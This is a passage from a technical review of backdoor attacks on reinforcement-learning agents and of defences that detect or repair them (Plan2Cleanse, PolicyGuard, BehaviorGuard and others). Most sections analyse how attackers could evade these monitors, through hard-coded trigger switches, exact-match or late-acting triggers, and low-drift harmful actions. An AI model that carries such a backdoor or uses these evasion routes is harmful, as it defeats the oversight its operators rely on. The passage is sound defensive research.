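With the trigger present, planning replacement actions raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse's unlearning. An honest agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any player. For ants, unlearning did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for planning. Planning also takes a lot of computation, with about 2,000 simulated steps for each replacement action for a humanoid. The mobile-network version needed only about 26 milliseconds per action.

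For Atari games, the method divides the frame into 49 cells of 12×12 pixels and paints over one cell at a time. If painting over exactly one of the cells changes the agent's action, that cell gets a vote. Unlike the search for opponent actions, this method needs frames that already contain the trigger. The evidence can be weak. With a square trigger, only 15 of 1,000 frames produced a vote, and 14 of these were for the right cell. Frames from an agent without a backdoor produced 18 votes, 9 of them for a single cell.

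The repair itself worked well in Pong, where the score with the trigger rose from 0.033 to 0.950. BIRD reached 0.960 and sanitisation 0.973, which was much better than sanitisation had done in the earlier comparisons. Chen, Chin and colleagues also tried to include SHINE, but could not reproduce its published performance, even after using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author.

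Plan2Cleanse used SleeperNets to plant its Atari backdoors, so its results are also evidence about how BIRD performs against that attack. BIRD's success in Pong doesn't contradict the calculation above, because each episode lasted a single point, so no state could be worth more than 1. In Breakout, BIRD raised the score only from 16.25 to 19.90, compared with a clean score of 22.93. However, BIRD's reported scores and standard deviations are the same with and without the trigger, which would be very unlikely if they came from separate tests.

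### Triggers the searches would miss

Chen, Chin and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Plan2Cleanse. Their closest test uses a trigger that rarely works, but those backdoors were not tuned to escape the search. They accept that the search may miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it from more starting points.

An attacker could begin with the Atari version, which works only if a single cell explains the action. If the agent responds to a patch in either of two places, the attacker can show both at once. When the defender paints over one patch, the agent still responds to the other, so no cell gets a vote. The defender could paint over pairs of cells instead, but with 1,176 pairs, each frame would take 24 times as long to check.

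Plan2Cleanse can also miss backdoors that cause failures late. For humanoids, it counts rewards over only 10 steps of search, so it would miss a backdoor that does no harm for the first 20 steps. The planner looks about five steps ahead when choosing a reply, so it could overlook the same harm. Both PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse detect a humanoid backdoor only if the humanoid falls, so they would miss one that makes it walk calmly in the wrong direction. Chen, Chin and colleagues point out that the defender can score any unwanted outcome in place of the reward, but the defender has to think of that outcome first.

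Other triggers fall outside the range these methods search. The in-distribution triggers that Vyas and colleagues studied blend into normal observations, whereas BIRD looks for a small, dense patch added to observations. A backdoor hard-coded outside the network can also defeat these searches.

PolicyCleanse succeeded more often when the real trigger was longer, probably because BackdooRL's agents respond to behaviour that only resembles the trigger. The search can then improve a candidate sequence gradually, because even a partial match somewhat harms the agent's performance.

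An attacker could remove this help by training the agent to ignore near misses, as the multi-vehicle attack on driving agents does. An ant's action consists of eight numbers. If each has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a random action has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching, and two in a row have a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance. With no reward for getting the first action right, tree search would do no better than guessing. None of the three methods' designers tested against such a trigger. The trigger would be harder for the attacker to perform, and the extra training might weaken the backdoor.

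A defender with access to the weights might still find the trigger sequence. The agent has to remember how much of the sequence it has seen, so a correct first action should leave a trace in its neurons' activations. The defender could reward the search for producing unusual activations, which would let the search make progress before the agent's behaviour changes.

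## Detecting abnormal behaviour instead of triggers: PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard

A trigger is only useful to an attacker if it changes what the agent does, however well it is hidden. Two defences from 2026 look for that change, regardless of the trigger's shape, place or timing. PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, ICML) measures how unfamiliar each combination of observation and action is. BehaviorGuard (Yu and colleagues, IJCAI) measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from their usual values. Both work while the agent is running, without retraining it.

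### Variance as a measure of unfamiliarity

PolicyGuard adapts the model behind EDGE, in which a recurrent network summarises each step and a Gaussian process predicts the final reward. The Gaussian process also gives a variance for each prediction, which is small near the training examples and large far from them. PolicyGuard uses this variance as its score. The defender fits the model to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment, each up to 200 steps long, and then scores new steps as they happen.

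Like EDGE, the model replaces the full data with a small set of representative points, Z. In simplified form, the score of a step x is

U(x) = k(x, x) − k_Zᵀ K_ZZ⁻¹ k_Z + (remaining uncertainty about the points in Z)

Here k is the kernel that measures similarity, k_Z lists the similarities between x and each representative point, and K_ZZ holds the similarities among those points. With a single representative point and no remaining uncertainty, the score is 1 − k². A step 0.5 away from the point has similarity exp(−½ × 0.5²) = 0.88 and score 0.22. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.14 and the score is 0.98.

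The model uses rewards only during training, so in principle PolicyGuard can flag a backdoor that doesn't reduce the agent's reward. However, its network learns to summarise steps in the way that best predicts rewards. The summaries may therefore leave out differences that don't affect the reward, such as a delivery robot's short pause beside a door.

Guo and Huang offer a proof that triggered steps will score higher on average. It assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the representative points than clean steps do, which is most of what a defender would want to know. Even with that assumption, the proof has a gap, so the case for PolicyGuard depends on its experiments. A step that is farther from every representative point does not always have a higher variance. For example, if two representative points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.8 to both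 has a variance of 0.33. A step with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 is farther from both, but its variance is only 0.24.

They also show that, with enough clean data, the variance of any step of normal behaviour approaches zero. This should reduce false alarms. But the variance of a harmful action also approaches zero if the agent sometimes takes it in similar situations during normal play.

### Scoring a step before the episode ends

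Part of EDGE's model depends on a summary of the whole episode, but a defender who wants to stop an attack can't wait for the episode to end. PolicyGuard therefore uses pseudo-trajectories. It takes the real steps so far, adds the remaining steps from a recorded clean episode, and calculates the variance at the current step. It repeats this with many different endings and takes the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

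Suppose eight endings give variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.40. The ordinary mean is 0.084, mostly because of the last value. The interquartile mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest values, is 0.04. In Guo and Huang's tests, detection got worse with fewer than 64 endings.

### Hard-coded backdoors

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on TrojDRL's targeted attack in three Atari games and on BackdooRL in four two-player games. They also built hard-coded versions of both attacks. In a hard-coded backdoor, the attacker leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds an if-statement that switches to a second, failing policy when the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues had used a hard-coded victim only to generate BackdooRL's training games, whereas Guo and Huang kept the two policies separate in the finished agent.

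The table shows average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. SCALE-UP is a defence for image classifiers that checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are scaled up. The hard-coded tests replace Neural Cleanse with B3D, which needs only the agent's outputs.

| Defence | Patch, learned | Opponent's actions, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's actions, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
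| Neural Cleanse / B3D | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

STRIP did best on learned patches, but it needs the agent's action probabilities, whereas PolicyGuard needs only the observations and chosen actions. Only SHINE and PolicyGuard did better than chance on hard-coded backdoors.

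Guo and Huang attribute these failures to the absence of learning or optimisation in a hard-coded backdoor. The if-statement also responds only to an exact match, so a search can't use near matches to find the trigger. A 3×3 patch of grey values has about 5 × 10²¹ possible patterns (256⁹), too many to try one by one. STRIP probably fails because blending two images alters the patch, so it no longer matches the if-statement and the prediction changes as it would for a normal image.

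A user with the agent's source code could find the if-statement by reading it, so this attack is best suited to agents that run on someone else's server or come as compiled programs. InfrectroRL, the weight-editing attack by Vyas and colleagues, hides a similar switch inside the network, but neither of the 2026 papers reports a test against it.

The comparison with SHINE is less informative than it looks. Guo and Huang gave none of the competing defences access to triggered episodes, but SHINE was built to learn from triggered failures. They also used a quantity from SHINE's model to score individual steps, whereas Yuan and colleagues had judged SHINE mainly by how well the agent played after retraining. The scores of 0.819 and 0.796 suggest that SHINE's model can detect unusual steps even without its normal evidence, but they don't measure how well SHINE would remove these backdoors.

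### False alarms

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against Q-Incept, the attack that keeps altered rewards within the normal range. In Pong, the AUROC was 0.843. PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of the triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of the clean ones. In Breakout, it caught 79.6% and wrongly flagged 9.7%.

At Pong's false-positive rate, an episode of 200 clean steps would produce about 20 false alarms. If one step in 100 were triggered, only 7% of the alarms would be real. In a plain-language summary for the conference, Guo and Huang write that the system rarely raises false alarms during normal operation, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

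A defender could wait for several alarms within a few steps before responding. If the errors were independent, requiring three alarms in four steps would cut the false-alarm rate in Pong from 10.1% to 0.4% and still catch 74% of four-step attacks. Guo and Huang found that a backdoored agent usually needs at least seven bad steps to fail in Atari games and ten in the two-player games, so the defender would often have time to wait. But neighbouring steps resemble each other, so one unusual, harmless situation could easily set off three alarms. An attacker who needs only one bad action would also evade this rule.

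Their choice of test steps could also affect the scores. They started the trigger with a probability of 0.2 at each step and kept it on until the game ended, so it would appear within the first ten steps in 89% of episodes. They scored only the first four triggered steps. If the clean steps came from whole episodes, the test compared early triggered steps with mostly later clean ones, and some of the measured difference may come from timing.

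Choices like this can greatly affect results. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests another kind of anomaly detector and compares normal and abnormal steps from matching times. The AUROC gain in its simpler pilot test was about ten times as large as in the main test.

PolicyGuard's AUROC stayed fairly stable for patches from 3×3 to 6×6 and for opponents' signals of 5 to 20 steps. Random noise did little harm up to a magnitude of 0.2, but stronger noise did a lot. Guo and Huang report AUROCs above 0.85 in Run to Goal with ants for every signal length, but their main test gives 0.766 for the same game, which is hard to explain. This is also the only game in which SHINE beat PolicyGuard on a learned backdoor, with a score of 0.781 in the main test.

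Once PolicyGuard raises an alarm, something else has to decide what the agent should do. Guo and Huang suggest using a safe default action or a method such as SHINE. Staying still for a moment is often safe in Pong, but a car on a motorway may have no safe default action.

### Two adaptive tests of PolicyGuard

In the main adaptive test, the attacker knows how PolicyGuard works and tries to make the induced actions look normal. Guo and Huang ran this test in two environments, You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal with humanoids. They added noise to the victim's normal actions and adjusted it until the variance matched that of clean play, about 0.035. They then chose a random sequence of opponent actions as the trigger and trained the victim to respond to it with the noisy actions.

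The agent did not learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%, including BackdooRL's usual 20%. Above 40%, the attack began to work, but the agent's clean performance fell substantially and the variance rose well above its normal level. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot have a working attack, good clean performance and low variance at the same time.

This is good evidence against the attack they tried. A network has trouble learning two slightly different responses to similar situations, and heavy poisoning damages what it has already learned. But their hard-coded attack avoids both problems. An attacker could leave the clean policy untouched and use an if-statement to switch to the noisy actions. With no backdoor to train into the network, clean performance would stay the same, and the variance should stay near the attacker's target of 0.035. Guo and Huang did not test this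 combination. Whether it would be a serious attack depends on how much damage the noisy actions do, which they do not report separately.

Their search for evasive actions was also limited, because adding noise to a good action mostly produces slightly worse versions of it. An attacker could instead look for the most harmful action among all those with low variance, including good actions taken a moment too late.

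The other adaptive test, in Breakout, changes the trigger instead of the action. The attacker optimises the patch to minimise its variance under one Gaussian process, then trains the backdoored agent with it. The defender fits a new model to that agent. PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary patch. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch was too closely fitted to the first model, and that the bad actions led to unusual observations anyway. An attacker could address the first problem by optimising the patch against many models. The second is harder to avoid, because making the patch look familiar does not do the same for the resulting action.

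### BehaviorGuard's drift score

From clean runs, the defender calculates the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability that the policy gives each action k. At time t, the behavioural drift score is

BDS_t = ½ Σ_k ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε))²

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent has three actions, with usual probabilities μ = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a standard deviation of 0.2 for each. If the probabilities are now (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the differences are 2.5, −1.25 and −1.25 standard deviations. The score is ½ × (6.25 + 1.56 + 1.56), or about 4.7.

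BehaviorGuard evaluates a whole run by combining the average drift score with a tail statistic, the share of steps with rare drift scores. It estimates how common each score is with a kernel density estimate, which works like a smoothed histogram. A score counts as rare if its estimated density is below the 5th percentile for clean runs.

BehaviorGuard then calculates how many standard deviations the average and the tail statistic are from their clean values, adds the two numbers and divides by √2. If a run's average drift is 1 standard deviation above normal and its tail statistic is 3 above, the combined score is 4/√2, or about 2.8. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 will exceed it.

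Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts the action probabilities even when no trigger is present, because the policy must remain able to respond to the trigger. In their plots, the drift scores of backdoored Breakout agents were more spread out than those of a clean agent. In Sumo, the scores of agents backdoored with BackdooRL were more concentrated. These patterns are evidence about the attacks they tested, but they don't hold for every backdoor. A hard-coded backdoor, for example, leaves the normal policy unchanged, so it causes no shift until the trigger appears.

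For teams and two-player games, BehaviorGuard also measures how quickly the density of the drift scores changes from step to step. In the three two-player games, this raised the share of triggered episodes it caught from 45–52% to 88–92%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It is unclear how BehaviorGuard applies the drift formula in these games, where the actions are continuous and have no separate probabilities. The paper lists extending the method to continuous-action policies as future work.

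### Replacing suspicious actions

BehaviorGuard also tries to stop the damage. It treats a step as abnormal if the step's drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for clean steps. After five abnormal steps in a row, it begins replacing the agent's action with a reference action, with 50% probability at each step. The reference action for step t is the action the agent took most often at step t in clean runs.

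This is quick to compute but doesn't depend on what is happening in the game. At step 300 of a Pong game, BehaviorGuard uses the most common action from step 300 of earlier games, regardless of where the ball is.

The results are better than this suggests. The first four rows of the table show average scores, and the rest show percentages of games won. Yu and colleagues do not report results for BIRD in Pong or SHINE in Seaquest.

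| Task | Clean, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BIRD | Trigger, SHINE | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 404.0 | 570.9 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 653.2 | 951.5 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,630.8 | – | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 33.0 | 15.9 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
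| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9 | 18.8 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 99.1 | 21.9 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| StarCraft, COMA | 95.1 | 35.7 | 93.6 | 88.1 | 94.2 |

The Pong result is puzzling because the agent scored slightly more with the trigger on than with no trigger at all, even though about half of its actions should still have been the attacker's and the other half took no account of the ball. One possible explanation is that Atari games can unfold almost identically from the same starting point, so a fixed sequence of actions may work well. But the attacker's actions should soon change the game enough that the sequence no longer fits, and such a sequence would be of little use to a car in traffic. It would help to know how the agent plays with random replacement actions and from varied starting positions.

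BehaviorGuard is also fast. In Atari games, setting it up and running 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for state sanitisation and nearly 7 hours for SHINE. The agent took 18% longer to run with BehaviorGuard than with no defence.

### SHINE and sequential triggers

Yu and colleagues then compared the three defences on other kinds of attack. They measured recovery as

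(score with defence − triggered score) / (clean score − triggered score)

For BehaviorGuard in Pong, this is (18.2 − 2.1) / (16.9 − 2.1), or 1.09. A value above 1 means the defended agent did better than it originally did without a trigger.

| Defence | Ordinary attacks | Reward-constrained attack | Sequential trigger, single agent | Sequential trigger, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
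| SHINE | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.054 | 1.090 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

In the single-agent version of the sequential attack, a patch moves clockwise through the four corners over four steps, and the agent misbehaves afterwards. SHINE's recovery fell from 1.074 to 0.875, which is far from a complete failure. The attack looks difficult for SHINE because the patch moves and disappears before the misbehaviour begins.

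The agent's stack of frames may explain why. If these agents saw the usual four frames at once, then at the end of the sequence the stack would contain all four patches, each always in the same frame and corner. SHINE could then represent the whole trigger with a fixed mask of 36 entries. A longer sequence, or one with varying gaps between the patches, would be a harder test.

The recovery figures also have large spreads, 0.16 for SHINE and 0.07 for BehaviorGuard, so their ranges overlap. Yu and colleagues write that SHINE struggles with the sequential triggers in two-player games, but their results hardly support this. SHINE recovered 95% of the lost win rate in You Shall Not Pass, 85% in Run to Goal and more than 100% in Sumo. The reward-constrained attack reduced SHINE's recovery more than either sequential attack did.

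Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about BehaviorGuard. They leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

### Harmful actions that look ordinary

Such an attacker could start from the fact that the drift score ignores the agent's situation. Suppose a Pong agent moves up with 90% probability in half of clean states and down with 90% probability in the other half, with the remaining 10% split equally between the opposite direction and staying still. Up and down then each have a mean probability of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.425, while the probability of staying still is always 0.05. The drift score is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 whether the agent confidently moves up or down.

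A backdoor that makes the agent confidently move down when it should move up leaves this score at exactly 1. The average drift and the tail statistic don't change either, so BehaviorGuard can't detect the attack. PolicyGuard is more likely to detect it, because it scores the action together with the observation, and moving away from the ball should be unfamiliar. A defender could improve BehaviorGuard in the same way by calculating the usual probabilities separately for each kind of situation.

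The attacker can also exploit the five-step rule without retraining anything. If the trigger appears for four steps and then disappears for one, BehaviorGuard never replaces an action, as long as the agent returns to normal immediately. The score for the whole run might still raise an alarm, but only if enough steps are abnormal, and an attack like BadRL needs very few.

The attacks in these tests are comparatively easy to detect. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* describes a fixed target action as the current standard for backdoor attacks. An agent that repeats one action regardless of the situation will soon behave unlike a normal agent. A defence that detects such attacks may still miss a subtler one, such as an attack that makes a car brake half a second late.

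There is some theory on how much an attacker gains from restraint. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, studied attackers who alter an agent's actions on the way to the environment. They treat detection as the problem of noticing when a random process has changed. If a detector raises a false alarm once every F steps on average, and F is large, the worst-case average delay before it notices an attack is at least about

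ln(F) / I

where I is the average information that each step gives about whether an attack is under way. It is a KL divergence between behaviour with and without the attack.

Suppose an agent in some recurring situation takes a safe action 90% of the time and a risky one 10% of the time. If an attack makes it always take the risky action, I is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3, and with F = 10,000 even the best detector needs about 4 steps. If the attack only lowers the safe action to 80%, I is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.044, and the best detector needs about 210 steps. This smaller change still doubles how often the agent takes the risky action, which could matter a lot if that action sometimes causes a crash.

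In an inventory-management example, Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks that did similar damage. The one optimised to avoid detection took roughly three times as long to detect. It chose its actions partly at random, which they found generally helps the attacker. Their setting differs from a backdoor in one important way, because the defender sees the agent's intended action, not the altered one. The trade-off between damage and detectability should still apply to PolicyGuard and BehaviorGuard, since no method of scoring steps can extract information that the behaviour does not contain.

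Some attacks don't change the agent's behaviour. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who supplies a policy that is close to optimal but easy to exploit. The trigger is a small change in how the environment responds, such as a slightly mistimed motor. The policy follows the same rule with or without the trigger, but the rule leads to bad results when the trigger is present. The policy's normal return must stay within a small fraction of the best possible, and the trigger can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount.

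A robot might have a choice of two routes of almost equal length, one of which passes a steep drop. The attacker's policy tends to choose that route. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of ten steps beside the drop, it falls on 1% of trips. If the attacker raises that chance to 1.1% per step, it falls on about 10% of trips. At each step, the robot still does what it would normally do in that position. PolicyGuard might detect an unusual sequence of positions, but perhaps only once the robot had begun to slip. This attack requires access to the robot or its surroundings during use, so it is harder to carry out than showing a patch to a camera.

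### What counts as normal

Both defences also depend on good examples of normal behaviour. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes contain up to 4 million steps. A car that makes ten decisions a second would need about 111 hours of driving to collect that many, and the data would still miss many rare situations. Guo and Huang use at most 600 representative points to cover all of these steps. A harmless but uncommon situation may have no point nearby, so it could look as suspicious as an attack. If the defender raises the alarm threshold to tolerate such situations, an attacker can use them to avoid detection.

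Normal behaviour also changes over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, lists faulty sensors, physical disturbances and slow changes in the environment among the problems that working agents face. Any of these could set off an alarm, even though none is an attack. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard only in simulations and acknowledge that its variance may be less reliable in the real world. Yu and colleagues note that BehaviorGuard may need recalibrating when the agent meets new opponents or its owner updates the policy.

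Recalibration gives an attacker another opportunity, because new data from the operating environment may contain triggered steps, which the defence will then treat as normal. In a simple Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, ten examples of the same step reduce the variance at that step from 1 to 0.09. PolicyGuard's few hundred representative points might not cover such a small group, but an attacker who showed the trigger often enough could make triggered steps look normal.

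Even the original clean data may include the trigger and the agent's response to it if they come from a tampered simulator, as in the Daze attack by Rathbun and colleagues. Using a simulator from an unrelated developer would reduce this risk, but differences between the two simulators could cause false alarms.
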